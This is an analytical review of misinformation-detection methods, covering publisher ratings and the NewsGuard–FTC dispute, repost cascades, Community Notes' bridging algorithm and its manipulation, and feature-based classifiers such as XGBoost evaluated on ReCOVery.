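To find out what people look for, Heuer and Glassman watched journalists and members of the state parliament in Bremen, Germany, assess live news websites while thinking aloud. They chose politicians to cover a wide range of political views. The researchers identified eleven criteria and judged six of them hard to manipulate: content, political alignment, authors, professional standards, the sources a site uses, and reputation. The other five were writing style, self-description, advertisements, ownership and website design. The researchers based this division on their own reasoning and did not test whether each criterion could be faked. The example of the invented editor suggests that authors may be easier to fake than they thought.

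Every method measures new and small outlets poorly. Three quarters of the fake news sites on Przybyła's list had disappeared within two years, and a rater may need much of that time to notice a site. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the program judged each website by majority vote over its articles and did worse on websites with fewer than 100 articles. Kondrup and colleagues removed websites with fewer than three links from their map because people are less likely to come across them. This rule is sensible for a search engine, but it would tend to exclude both a new local paper and a week-old hoax site.

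A classifier trained on one country's press may also rate foreign outlets as unreliable because their habits differ. Treating unrated outlets as unreliable penalises honest newcomers, but treating them as reliable lets any outlet escape a bad rating by moving to a new web address. It is safest to record "unrated" as a separate category and rely on other evidence.

### The legal dispute over NewsGuard

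Ratings also affect publishers' income, because advertisers use them to decide where to advertise. Critics accuse NewsGuard of rating conservative sites unfairly, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition regulator, has taken up the complaint. In September 2025, it allowed the advertising group Omnicom to buy a rival under an order that bars Omnicom from denying advertising to publishers because of their political or ideological viewpoint, unless a client expressly asks it to (FTC, 2025).

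NewsGuard (2026) sued the FTC in February, calling the order a blacklist and alleging that the regulator had made a sweeping demand for information in order to burden it. In April the FTC and a group of states accused three more advertising groups, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, of colluding on common standards to keep advertisements away from "misinformation". The complaint also criticised the role of NewsGuard and another rater, the Global Disinformation Index. NewsGuard replied in a statement published by MediaPost that it did not work with those agencies and that its standards were non-partisan.

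The three groups settled, and the FTC then dropped its demand to NewsGuard (The Washington Times, 2026). A judge denied NewsGuard an injunction because it had not shown irreparable harm, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. NewsGuard appealed, and Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that at a hearing the appeal judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm it had suffered.

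The case concerns competition and free speech, and it will probably not settle whether the ratings are accurate. Counting the low scores on each side of politics can't settle it either, because if conservative sites score lower on average, the rater may be biased or the sites may publish more false stories. Researchers could separate these explanations by drawing random articles from outlets across the political spectrum, hiding where each came from, and having people with different politics check the facts. A biased rater would give different scores to outlets with similar error rates.

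The outcome matters to researchers because so many collections take their labels from these organisations. If a rater closes, changes its criteria or stops covering some outlets under legal pressure, detectors that depend on it will change too.

### Language models as raters

A language model could rate far more outlets than a human team. Kondrup and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, the name of each website and asked for a rating. Its average error was 0.162, barely better than the 0.167 from giving every website the mean rating. Web search reduced the error only to 0.158. When classifying websites as reliable or unreliable, the model was correct 52.8% of the time without search and 54.4% with it, about the same as giving every website the same answer, though most of the websites in this task were not news outlets.

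The model often refused to answer, almost always because it lacked information about the website. Without search, it refused about 20% of the websites in the rating task and 40% in the labelling task, compared with about 5% with search. Kondrup and colleagues take the refusals as evidence that a model without search is inadequate, but refusing to rate an unknown outlet is better than guessing, and human raters also leave most websites unrated. The error barely changed with search, which is the more serious finding because it suggests that search mainly raised the model's confidence enough for it to answer. Larger and newer models may do better, but if they find and repeat NewsGuard's published opinion, their ratings will add no independent evidence.

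### Whether seeing the source helps readers

Research is mixed on whether people detect misinformation better when they can see its source. Kondrup and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Sultan and colleagues as showing that they do, but Pfänder and Altay's larger meta-analysis found no significant advantage.

An outlet's name can help only readers who know something about the outlet, and it adds little if the headline already looks as doubtful as its publisher. A rating supplies the missing knowledge. Heuer and Glassman cite earlier research in which labels describing the source were effective, but add that platforms rarely label entire websites. Readers may also fail to use relevant knowledge they have, as in the experiment on Exxon's funding of climate denial.

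Teaching people to investigate a source has better support. Professional fact-checkers tend to leave an unfamiliar website quickly and look up what others say about it, which is known as lateral reading. Heuer and Glassman describe a field study across a school district in which lessons in lateral reading significantly improved high-school students' judgement of online content. They also cite experiments in the United States and India with ten tips published by Facebook, including investigating the source and looking closely at the web address. The tips improved people's discernment, and in the United States the improvement was still measurable several weeks later. Since readers received all ten tips together, the experiments did not isolate the effect of the advice about sources.

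### Impostors and exceptions

A fake news site can appear credible by impersonating a trusted outlet. For example, a site impersonating the *Courier* might copy its layout and publish at an address with one extra letter. The PolitiFact list that Przybyła used included 49 impostor sites alongside 192 ordinary fake news sites.

How a detector rates a site impersonating the *Courier* depends on how it identifies the source. If it looks up the exact web address, it will find no rating and treat the site as a new outlet. If it learned to recognise the *Courier* from its text, it will see the words "Courier staff" and give the copy the real paper's good label. A false article can also carry a real reporter's name, and the detector would then judge it by that reporter's record. Links are harder to fake, because the impostor can link to the *Courier* but cannot make the *Courier* link back. None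 of these methods helps with a screenshot of a forged article, which has no address or links.

Even when an outlet is correctly identified, a report can be more or less accurate than the outlet's record suggests. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a *Daily Mail* report from September 2018 that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen for $95 million. The report was accurate and resembled what highly rated outlets published that day, but it carried the label "unreliable" because the *Daily Mail* did. A classifier trained on such labels learns to flag some accurate reports as unreliable.

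It makes more sense to use an outlet's record to set the starting odds that an article is false, then adjust them for evidence about the article itself. In the invented example, 4% of the *Courier*'s articles are false, which gives odds of 1 to 24, and 40% of the *Eagle*'s are, which gives odds of 2 to 3. Suppose an article relies on an unnamed source, and that at both papers false articles are three times as likely as true ones to do this (a likelihood ratio of 3). The odds that the article is false then rise to 1 to 8 for the *Courier*, a probability of 11%, and to 2 to 1 for the *Eagle*, or 67%.

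A *Courier* article would need a likelihood ratio of 24 to reach even a 50% chance of being false, far higher than a typical cue provides. A detector built on cues will therefore miss most of the false stories that reliable outlets publish, and those are the ones that readers and other journalists are most likely to believe. Catching them requires someone to check their claims.

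## Measuring general acceptability

A program measures general acceptability from other people's reactions to an article. Unlike the publisher's record, which exists before the article appears, these reactions build up only as the article spreads. The program cannot observe belief directly, so it relies on one of four substitutes.

| What the program observes | Typical features | Why it may differ from belief |
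|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Number of views | People see posts that they reject |
| Sharing | Share counts, size and shape of the spread | People also share to mock, warn or ask |
| Expressed agreement | Likes, proportion of replies that support or deny the claim | Few people reply, and those who do may have strong opinions |
| Considered judgement | Ratings from people who were asked to assess accuracy | Raters can make the same mistake |

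The garden post's six hundred shares belong in the second row. A program could not use them to determine how many residents believed the post or how many looked up the council's rules. Exposure is the weakest evidence of acceptance, but it can also cause acceptance, because repetition makes statements seem truer.

### Share counts and the shape of cascades

A cascade is an unbroken chain of reposts from one original post. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) describes cascades with four measures. Size is the number of users involved, depth is the number of steps from the original post to the most distant repost, and maximum breadth is the largest number of users at any one depth. Structural virality is the average distance between all pairs of users, which is low when one account broadcasts to many people and higher when a message passes from person to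 person.

Suppose five people repost a message. They might all repost the original, or each might repost the person before.

| Measure | All five repost the original | Each reposts the person before |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 6 | 6 |
| Depth | 1 | 5 |
| Maximum breadth | 5 | 1 |
| Structural virality | 1.67 | 2.33 |

*A Survey of Fake News* (2018) traces the use of size and depth to Castillo and colleagues. Their 2011 study, *Information Credibility on Twitter*, was an early attempt to classify tweets on trending topics automatically. It combined reposting patterns with features of the text, the users and the links, and reported precision and recall of 70% to 80%. People labeled the tweets by how credible they seemed, so the classifier learned to predict perceived credibility, which may differ from truth.

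Vosoughi and his co-authors traced about 126,000 cascades on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, all about claims that six fact-checking organisations had investigated, and used the organisations' verdicts to judge whether the claims were true. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Because fact-checkers might choose unusual rumours, three students investigated another 13,240 cascades that the organisations had not covered, and the pattern was the same.

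False cascades were also deeper, broader and more viral in structure. *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021) reanalysed the data with controls for size and found that the larger size of false cascades explained almost all of these differences, so shape may add little to size as a clue for detectors.

Suppose, for example, that small cascades have a depth of 2 and large ones a depth of 8, whether the story is true or false. If 10% of true cascades and 30% of false ones are large, the average depth is 2.6 for true stories and 3.8 for false ones. But among cascades of the same size, depth does not help identify the false stories, so a detector that already uses size would gain little from adding shape.

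### Why popularity can point either way

How widely a rumour spreads is not a dependable sign of falsehood either. Vosoughi and colleagues mention an earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook, in which true rumours received more shares than false ones. They caution that the sample was small and predates the rise of false news after 2013. In their own data, true rumours were more likely than false ones to start over 1,000 separate cascades. A program that counts how many people posted a claim independently might therefore favour true stories, while one that measures how far each post travelled might favour false ones.

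Measures of speed can also give conflicting results. *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023) found that false content in Chilean Twitter data took two hours to reach a size that true content reached in six. But *Network Inference from a Mixture of Diffusion Models for Fake News Mitigation* (2020) found longer average gaps between posts in fake cascades than in true ones. Both findings can be right, since a story may spread quickly at first and then attract occasional posts for weeks, which lengthens the average gap.

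People share messages for reasons other than believing them. Vosoughi and colleagues found that false stories were more novel than true ones, and suggest that novelty encourages sharing. An accurate report of an earthquake may spread just as widely because it matters to many people. The 2014 Twitter system, which ranked tweets by PageRank on retweets, treated popularity as a sign of credibility, while a detector trained on the 2018 data would probably do the opposite.

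### Replies and networks of users

Replies can show what people think of a message. A program can classify each reply's stance as supporting the claim, denying it or neither, and use the proportions as features. If 15 of 40 replies to the garden post deny that the council will issue fines, the proportion of denials is 0.375. The reply "I rang the council and there is no such rule" is much better evidence than "rubbish", but a simple count gives them equal weight. People may also support or deny a claim because of how well it fits their politics.

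The way researchers collect cascades can make replies look more useful than they are. Vosoughi and colleagues found their cascades by searching for replies that linked to fact-checking websites. A detector trained on such replies could learn to repeat the fact-checkers' verdicts, which new claims do not yet have.

In the same study, replies to false stories expressed more surprise and disgust, while replies to true stories expressed more sadness, anticipation, joy and trust. The largest difference was in surprise, with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (*D*) of 0.205. *D* is the widest gap between two cumulative distributions. With equal numbers of true and false items, the best single cut-off classifies (1 + *D*) ÷ 2 of them correctly, or about 60% for surprise.

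User features are weaker still. People who spread false stories had fewer followers, followed fewer accounts and had joined Twitter more recently. For follower counts, *D* was 0.104, so the best cut-off would correctly classify about 55% of users. Programs can also use the connections between users. *Network Inference* found that fake cascades broke into more disconnected groups, relative to the number of posts, than true ones.

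### How other people's ratings affect readers

Visible reactions can also change what the next reader believes, an effect known as social proof. Ruffo and Semeraro (2022), in *FAKENEWSLAB*, asked 7,298 Italian-speaking volunteers to label 20 news items true or false. One group saw only headlines and short excerpts. A second also saw the percentage of participants who had called each item true, and a third saw random percentages presented as real.

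| Information shown | Average correct out of 20 | Answers that agreed with the displayed majority |
|---|---|---|
| Headline and excerpt | 14.79 | – |
| Real ratings added | 15.31 | 79% |
| Random ratings added | 14.43 | 55% |

Real ratings raised participants' scores by about half an item, and random ratings lowered them by slightly less. Participants did not follow the crowd blindly, since they would have agreed with about 50% of the random ratings even if they had ignored them. But real ratings can mislead too. On one item that most participants got wrong, 64.5% of those who saw the real ratings gave the majority's wrong answer. An operator who faked ratings could also choose more believable percentages than the random number generator, which sometimes produced implausible ones.

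Likes may have less influence than comments. Ruffo and Semeraro cite research in which negative comments made an article less convincing, while a high or low number of likes alone did not.

### The case for crowds

The strongest argument for using crowds is that independent errors tend to cancel out. If 15 people judge a claim independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 79% of the time. But if a falsehood is persuasive enough that each person has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 21% of the time.

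Studies of considered judgements are encouraging. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which accuracy ratings from small, politically balanced groups of laypeople predicted whether most fact-checkers would call a headline true. The political balance stops one side's preferences from dominating the average.

How well a crowd does also depends on which experts it is compared with. In *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment*, Bhuiyan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked journalism students and freelance workers to rate the credibility of 50 articles on climate and the environment. Averages of about 15 ratings correlated at 0.9 with journalists' ratings but only 0.7 with scientists'. The journalists emphasised a publication's reputation, while the scientists emphasised accuracy and evidence. The crowd may have agreed more with the journalists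 because reputation is easier to judge. If so, its ratings partly duplicate the source credibility cue.

### Agreement among people who usually disagree

Community Notes, which Twitter (now X) began testing as Birdwatch in 2021, calls for a more considered judgement than sharing a post does. Contributors write notes that correct a post or add context, and other contributors rate how helpful each note is. The raters are therefore accepting or rejecting the correction, not the post itself. Meta adopted X's algorithm for its own version in 2025.

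At first, a note appeared publicly if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". One political camp could therefore publish a note if enough of its members rated it. In February 2022, the company switched to a bridging algorithm, which looks for agreement among people who usually disagree. Wojcik and colleagues give its formula:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is the leniency of rater *u*. The algorithm estimates a viewpoint for the rater, fᵤ, and for the note, fₙ, from past ratings. Their product is positive when rater and note are on the same side. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint, and it must reach 0.40 for the note to appear.

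Suppose raters fall into two groups, with viewpoints of +1 and −1, and μ + iᵤ = 0.3 for every rater. Two notes receive 40 ratings each.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the first camp | 36 of 36 | 16 of 20 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the second camp | 0 of 4 | 16 of 20 |
| Overall share | 90% | 80% |
| Simple majority | Appears | Appears |
| 84% rule | Appears | Does not appear |
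| Helpfulness, iₙ | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Bridging rule | Does not appear | Appears |

For note A, the camps' averages are 1 and 0, so 0.3 + iₙ + fₙ = 1 and 0.3 + iₙ − fₙ = 0. Solving these gives iₙ = 0.2 and fₙ = 0.5. For note B, both averages are 0.8, so iₙ = 0.5 and fₙ = 0.

The real algorithm also pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings. Laprevotte (2026) shows in *Needs More Ratings* that this amounts to multiplying the score by k ÷ (k + 8.97), where *k* is the number of ratings. Note B's score falls to 0.41, which still passes. With only 20 ratings in the same proportions, it would be 0.35, and the note would need more ratings to pass.

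The two camps need not be political. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, gives an example in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026). If contributors in some country divide mainly over a football star, the algorithm will learn that division and look for agreement across it. A note could then win agreement across that division and still mislead people about a political or ethnic conflict.

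### Accuracy, coverage and delay

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested notes in a survey experiment in December 2021. People who saw notes chosen by the bridging method were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. The experiment shows that the notes were persuasive, but it does not show that they were accurate.

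Direct evidence on accuracy is narrower. Laprevotte cites a 2024 study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate. *Community Notes* (2025) says only that helpful notes tend to be accurate in at least some domains. In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) had ten outside evaluators judge the helpfulness of 160 notes. Notes written after the switch to bridging scored higher on average than earlier ones (28.8 against 15.5), but the difference was not statistically significant.

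Coverage is a much clearer weakness. X published about 11% of the notes written between November 2025 and August 2026 (91,670 of 857,256). The Oversight Board cites a study in which 74% of misleading posts with an accurate proposed note never displayed it. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports NewsGuard's finding that the system failed to flag 93.1% of false claims about the US midterm elections. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that notes covered only 3% of the false Instagram posts that one fact-checking website had debunked.

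Published notes can also disappear as more ratings arrive. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared, and that notes on health and politics were especially likely to do so. *Fact-check?* (2026) explains that a note also cannot publicly confirm that a post is accurate, because X does not allow such notes to gain "Helpful" status.

A detector should therefore give a displayed note far more weight than a missing one. Suppose 7% of false posts and 0.1% of true ones display a note. A displayed note then has a likelihood ratio of 70, so it is very strong evidence that the post is false. A missing note has a ratio of 0.93, so it is almost no evidence that the post is true.

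Notes also arrive late, on average 26 hours after the post, while reposts on X have a half-life of about six hours, according to Bertani and colleagues. If reposting declined steadily at that rate, about 95% of reposts would come within those 26 hours. Laprevotte cites research with a lower figure, in which roughly 80% of a post's engagement came before the note. The difference may partly be due to a few very slow notes that raise the average delay.

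Language models can write notes faster, but people still have to rate the notes. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* links to a report that eight AI bots write half of X's notes. DiResta says in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that X itself runs the six that dominate. *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes raters' limited attention as the system's central constraint.

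Laprevotte proposes relaxing the requirement that notes receive many ratings. The proposed rule publishes a note if its support is at least as strong as that of several notes X has already published, with no more opposition. On past data, the rule would have published 35,945 notes that X did not. Notes published under both X's rule and the proposed one would have appeared a median of only 0.9 hours sooner.

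### Simulated consensus

People can use bots to make a false story look widely accepted, because bots can share it many times with little effort. Shao and colleagues found that bots were common among the most active spreaders of unreliable content. But bot activity is a poor test of whether a story is true. In Vosoughi and colleagues' data, bots accelerated true and false news about equally, and false news still spread further than true news after the researchers removed the bots from the data.

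Language models also make written agreement easy to fake. If an operator adds 60 generated replies supporting the garden post, the proportion of replies denying the fines falls from 15 in 40 to 15 in 100. A program can catch accounts that post identical text within seconds of one another, but it has less evidence to use when every AI-run persona has its own history, schedule and style.

The bridging rule handles crude attacks well. If a thousand bots always voted with the first camp, the algorithm would place them in that camp, and their "helpful" ratings would barely change note A's score. Sixteen accounts could do far more if they rated other notes as the second camp does until the algorithm placed them there, and then all rated note A as helpful. The second camp's average would rise from 0 to 0.8, the note's iₙ would rise from 0.2 to 0.6, and the note would appear.

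Laprevotte cites research showing that strategically placed accounts can manipulate the algorithm by feigning agreement between opposing sides. Blocking a correction is easier than promoting one. In Laprevotte's tests of X's system, one established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted, while five accounts together could promote only 4.0%. Adding the proposed rule, which speeds up publication, would cut suppression to 5.6% but raise promotion to 17.7%.

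The Oversight Board expects AI to make coordinated networks easier to create and run. It recommends that Meta initially not offer its notes in countries with a history of large disinformation networks. Meta requires contributors to have an account more than six months old and either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication, and it admits them at random from a waiting list. These rules make each fake persona harder to set up, though an operator can prepare accounts months in advance. Agreement among many contributors is hard to fake only if the platform can tell that they are real, independent people.

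### Late signals and missing data

Even genuine reactions are of limited use for early warning. Most cascades die out early, according to *Characterizing Information Propagation in Social Media with Branching Processes*, so a detector has little to measure at first. By the time a cascade is unusually large, many people have already seen the message. Testing on finished cascades therefore overstates how much these features would help in the first hour.

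Researchers also have less data than they once did. Vosoughi and his co-authors had funding and data from Twitter. X ended free access to its programming interface in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram.

The remaining data often don't show how a message spread. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) explains that platforms such as X, Bluesky and Threads credit every repost to the original author. The chain of five reposts in the earlier example would therefore look like five direct reposts, with a depth of 1 instead of 5. Researchers can try to infer the real path, but the risk of error grows with the size of the cascade.

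Community Notes is a partial exception, because X publishes the notes, their ratings and the algorithm. Meta has said it will release similar data. When the Oversight Board assessed Meta's programme in March 2026, Meta had given the Board only high-level figures, in confidence.

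## Combining the cues in one classifier

Each cue alone is weak evidence that a message is false. A classifier can combine several cues, which helps if they carry different information. In *Fake News Theories*, Cao and colleagues turned theories from psychology, communication and economics into eleven features, ten computed from the article and one from its publisher.

| Feature | Prediction for fake news | What the program computes |
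|---|---|---|
| Confidence | More certain language | Whether words of certainty outnumber words of uncertainty |
| Scarcity | More urgency | A yes-or-no judgement by a small language model, Gemma 2 |
| Negativity | More negative emotion | A sentiment score from −1 to 1 |
| Coherence | Less | The entity grid score |
| Logical consistency | Less | The share of neighbouring sentences linked by entailment |
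| Supporting evidence | Less | The density of quotations, links, dates and attributions, and the share of links to trusted domains |
| Repetition | More | GPT-4o mini's count of restated claims |
| Complexity | Less | A readability score |
| Vagueness | More | The output of a language model trained on vague sentences |
| Information gap | More | Headline punctuation and unusual topics |
| Source credibility | Less reputable source | The publisher's identity |

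Some of these features are only loosely connected to the theory behind them. The vagueness model was trained on the privacy policies of 100 websites, which have little in common with news. Cao and colleagues say they measure complexity with the "Flesch-Kincaid Reading Ease" score and treat higher values as more complex, but the standard Reading Ease score rises as a text gets easier. If they used it unchanged, their results mean that fake news is more complex, not simpler as they report.

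The classifier only partly covers the four cues. Two of its features measure coherence and one represents the source. None compares the article with a reader's beliefs or an outside record, so the classifier does not measure message consistency. Supporting evidence corresponds to the fifth criterion that Schwarz and his co-authors added to the original four.

General acceptability is missing too. Cao and colleagues say they could not test consensus because their three datasets contain no record of how articles spread or how sources are connected. This is not quite right for two of the three. *ReCOVery* (Zhou, Mulay and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection that includes 140,820 tweets sharing its articles, and *FakeNewsNet* (Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues, 2018) describes gathering replies, likes and retweets for the collection that contains GossipCop. However, ReCOVery publishes only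 the tweets' identification numbers, and X no longer lets researchers retrieve the posts for free. A program could still measure agreement between outlets without tweets by comparing ReCOVery articles about the same event.

### How XGBoost combines the features

Cao and colleagues combine the features with XGBoost, a widely used program that builds many small decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a number. XGBoost fits each new tree to the errors that the earlier trees leave, then adds up the numbers from all the trees and converts the sum into a probability.

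Suppose there are only two trees. The first adds 0.8 to an article's score if it has little supporting evidence, and the second subtracts 0.3 if the headline ends in a full stop. An article that meets both conditions scores 0.5. With even starting odds, the probability that it is fake is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.5), or 62%. A tree can also make one test depend on the result of another, for example by checking for vagueness only in articles with little evidence. This lets the program learn that a feature matters in some articles and not in others.

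### Results on COVID-19 news

The main results come from ReCOVery, a dataset of 2,029 articles about COVID-19. Zhou, Mulay and colleagues labelled each article by its publisher's reliability. They chose 22 sites with NewsGuard scores above 90 and 38 with scores below 30, and required Media Bias/Fact Check to agree. This leaves out the middling outlets, which are hardest to classify. Because the labels are based on publishers, the results below do not directly show how well a classifier recognises false articles.

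Cao and colleagues tested their classifier on 184 of the articles, 64 of them labelled fake. In *Is Less Really More?*, Cao, Nguyen and Zafarani (2025) used a split of the same size and fine-tuned XLNet, a pretrained language model. Their results are in the last two rows of the table.

| Information used | AUC | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full text (baseline) | 0.955 | 0.947 |
| Ten content features | 0.791 | 0.768 |
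| Confidence, scarcity and supporting evidence | 0.745 | – |
| Supporting evidence alone | 0.742 | – |
| Confidence and supporting evidence | 0.740 | – |
| Headline alone | 0.778 | 0.781 |
| Author's name alone | 0.776 | 0.745 |

The ten features together do about as well as a language model that reads only the headline, which averages 16 tokens (words or parts of words). They compare better with older methods. Zhou, Mulay and colleagues tested baselines on a different random split and got macro F1 scores of about 0.57 for rhetorical relations, 0.66 for counts of psychological word categories and 0.75 for a neural network that used text and images.

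Cao and colleagues describe the full-text baseline as XGBoost with TF-IDF, which represents an article by its word frequencies and gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection. But its reported AUC of 0.9553, margin of 0.0046 and F1 of 94.71 exactly match the results in *Is Less Really More?* for XLNet on the full text of ReCOVery. Two such different methods are very unlikely to produce identical results, so the baseline is probably XLNet. A true TF-IDF baseline might score lower, since neural networks using TF-IDF were about 90% accurate on ReCOVery in the 2025 paper, compared with 95.6% for XLNet. Using the ten features instead of TF-IDF may therefore lose less accuracy than the table suggests.

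The figures for single features also conflict. *Fake News Theories* says in one passage that individual features typically had AUCs between 50.0% and 70.5%, but in another it gives 0.742 for supporting evidence and 0.709 for confidence. The publisher feature can't explain the difference, because neither of these features uses it. The higher figures may be accuracies, since the paper also calls the values in its chart of feature pairs accuracy in the caption but AUC in the text. If so, 0.742 should be compared with the 65% accuracy that a program would get by calling every test article true.

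The 0.791 figure is for "all ten features", which apparently means the ten content features without the publisher. Leaving out the publisher would make sense, since a program given each publisher's label could classify every ReCOVery article perfectly.

With so few test articles, an AUC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.04. The three-feature set's lead of 0.003 over supporting evidence alone is therefore meaningless, and adding confidence to supporting evidence slightly lowered the score. The larger gain from using all ten features is more plausible, but it needs to be tested on more articles. Cao and colleagues describe the gains among the strongest small combinations as modest. They also take the fact that most features are almost uncorrelated as a sign that each adds unique information, although random numbers would be uncorrelated too.

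### What feature importance measures

Feature importance describes how much a trained model relies on a feature. In XGBoost, a common measure is how much the tests on that feature reduced the error during training. Feature importance differs from the accuracy of a model that uses only that feature. It also differs from the result of an ablation, in which researchers remove the feature, retrain the model and measure the drop in performance.

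Suppose two features are exact copies and each has an AUC of 0.74 alone. XGBoost might use only the first, giving it all the importance and the second none. But removing either one would not reduce performance, because the other could replace it. A feature can therefore predict well alone, yet have no importance in the full model and make no difference in an ablation. Similar redundancy may explain why supporting evidence, the best single feature on ReCOVery, was not among the two most important in the full model.

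Those two were the publisher's identity, which accounted for 45.8% of the total, and complexity. On GossipCop, the publisher accounted for 97.2%. The difference probably reflects how researchers built the collections. Shu and colleagues took GossipCop's true stories from one website, E! Online, so a single test could identify most of them. In ReCOVery, a program would need many tests to learn the labels of several dozen publishers. Cao and colleagues warn that publisher identity may simply be tied to the labels, and that its importance does not show that credibility is the strongest sign of misinformation.

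They also use SHAP, a method that divides a single prediction among the features. Each feature's share is the average amount it adds to the prediction across every order in which the features could be added. Suppose the model gives an article a 35% chance of being fake with no features, 50% with evidence alone, 45% with the headline alone and 70% with both. Evidence adds 15 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, so its share is 20. The headline's share is 15, and the two shares add up to the full 35-point rise.

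Cao and colleagues report that higher complexity and sentiment scores pushed predictions towards fake news, but they also found that fake articles had lower average scores on both. A model with many features can produce this kind of reversal, but a simpler explanation may be that they read their SHAP chart backwards. They code true articles as 1, and SHAP charts normally show pushes towards the class coded 1.

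### Whether the same features matter in other collections

Cao and colleagues say that complexity, logical consistency, coherence and negativity made stable contributions across datasets, and conclude that cognitive and linguistic signals "generalize beyond domains". They trained a separate model on each dataset and compared the features' importance, but did not train a model on one dataset and test it on another.

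Importance scores measure how much a model relies on a cue, but not whether the cue points to fake or true news. A model trained on one collection may therefore fail on another even if the cues rank identically in both. Suppose fake articles are more negative than true ones in the first collection and less negative in the second. Negativity could be equally important in both, but a model trained on the first would count it as evidence that an article in the second is fake, when it is evidence that the article is true.

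The feature rankings for ReCOVery and Fake_And_Real_News, a collection of mostly political articles, were only weakly correlated, with a Spearman correlation of 0.167 and a Kendall correlation of 0.111. Both measures are 1 for identical rankings and average 0 for random ones. The two values are consistent with a comparison of nine features, in which 20 of the 36 pairs would be in the same order in both datasets and 16 in the opposite order. Nine features are too few to rule out moderate agreement or moderate disagreement, but the result does not support the claim that the rankings are stable. Cao and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that the features' importance depends on the dataset.

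### An earlier detector based on theories of deception

The earlier *Fake News Early Detection* (Zhou, Jain and colleagues, 2019) shows more clearly what such features add to ordinary text analysis. Its detector uses only the article, so that it can identify fake news before the news spreads. It counts words, grammatical patterns and rhetorical relations. It also computes 116 features inspired by theories of deception and clickbait, such as the share of swear words, the variety of verbs and the similarity between headline and body. One theory holds that accounts of real events contain more sensory detail than invented ones, so the detector counts words about seeing, hearing and feeling.

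They tested the detector on 240 articles from PolitiFact and 180 from BuzzFeed, half of them fake. Fact-checkers had labelled the articles individually, which avoids the problem of publisher-level labels. The table gives accuracy with XGBoost.

| Features used | PolitiFact | BuzzFeed |
|---|---|---|
| Rhetorical relations | 62.1% | 65.8% |
| Theory-based features | 74.5% | 72.2% |
| Word frequencies | 85.6% | 82.3% |
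| Words and grammar | 85.8% | 84.5% |
| Words, grammar and theory-based features | 89.2% | 87.9% |
| Words, grammar and rhetorical relations | 86.8% | 84.8% |
| All features | 86.5% | 85.5% |

Adding the theory-based features to words and grammar raised accuracy by 3.4 points in both collections. But when the model already included rhetorical relations, adding the theory-based features lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on PolitiFact and raised it by 0.7 on BuzzFeed. A feature's value in an ablation therefore depends on which other features remain. Removing rhetorical relations from the full model improved it, perhaps because weak features add noise when there are few training articles.

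Zhou, Jain and their co-authors present the combination without rhetorical relations as their model. It slightly outperformed a rival that also used data on how the news spread (87.8% against 86.4%). They seem to have chosen it after seeing the results, which biases comparisons in its favour. On PolitiFact, its lead over the full model is six or seven articles if they tested each article once.

Fake articles had more swear words and emotional words in both collections, as the theories predicted, but contrary to the theories, words about thinking and perception hardly separated true articles from fake ones. The word features have a different weakness, because the most useful ones on PolitiFact included "nominee", "hillary" and "debate", which relate more to the 2016 election than to deception.

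### A Bayesian model of the reader

Most detectors judge the message without modeling its reader. In *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility*, a work in progress, Madhyastha (2026) simulates readers who combine a prior belief with the wording of a claim. Each simulated reader is limited in how far they reason about a speaker's intentions, how much detail their prior belief keeps, and how many similar claims they can remember.

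The starting belief that a claim is true is

starting belief = γ × [β/(β + 1) × P + 1/(β + 1) × 0.5] + (1 − γ) × 0.5

where *P* is the probability from the reader's full prior, β is how much of that prior the reader keeps, and γ is the credibility of the source, from 0 to 1. Suppose a politician's record gives *P* = 0.2, with β = 1 and γ = 0.8. The starting belief is 0.38. If the wording is twice as likely to come from a false claim as from a true one, Bayes' rule lowers the belief to about 23%.

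If the same politician's credibility falls to 0.1, the formula raises the starting belief from 0.38 to 0.485, because low credibility moves the belief towards even odds. Oddly, a reader who already expects a speaker to lie trusts that speaker more after learning they are unreliable.

Madhyastha simulated nine readers and fed statistics about their beliefs into a simple classifier. The main test used 5,000 claims from LIAR, a collection of short political statements that PolitiFact had rated, and 5,000 from MultiFC, which combines claims from 26 fact-checking sites.

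| Features | LIAR, AUC | MultiFC, AUC | MultiFC, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated readers | 0.930 | 0.840 | 0.417 |
| Simple features of the text and source | 1.000 | 0.879 | 0.439 |
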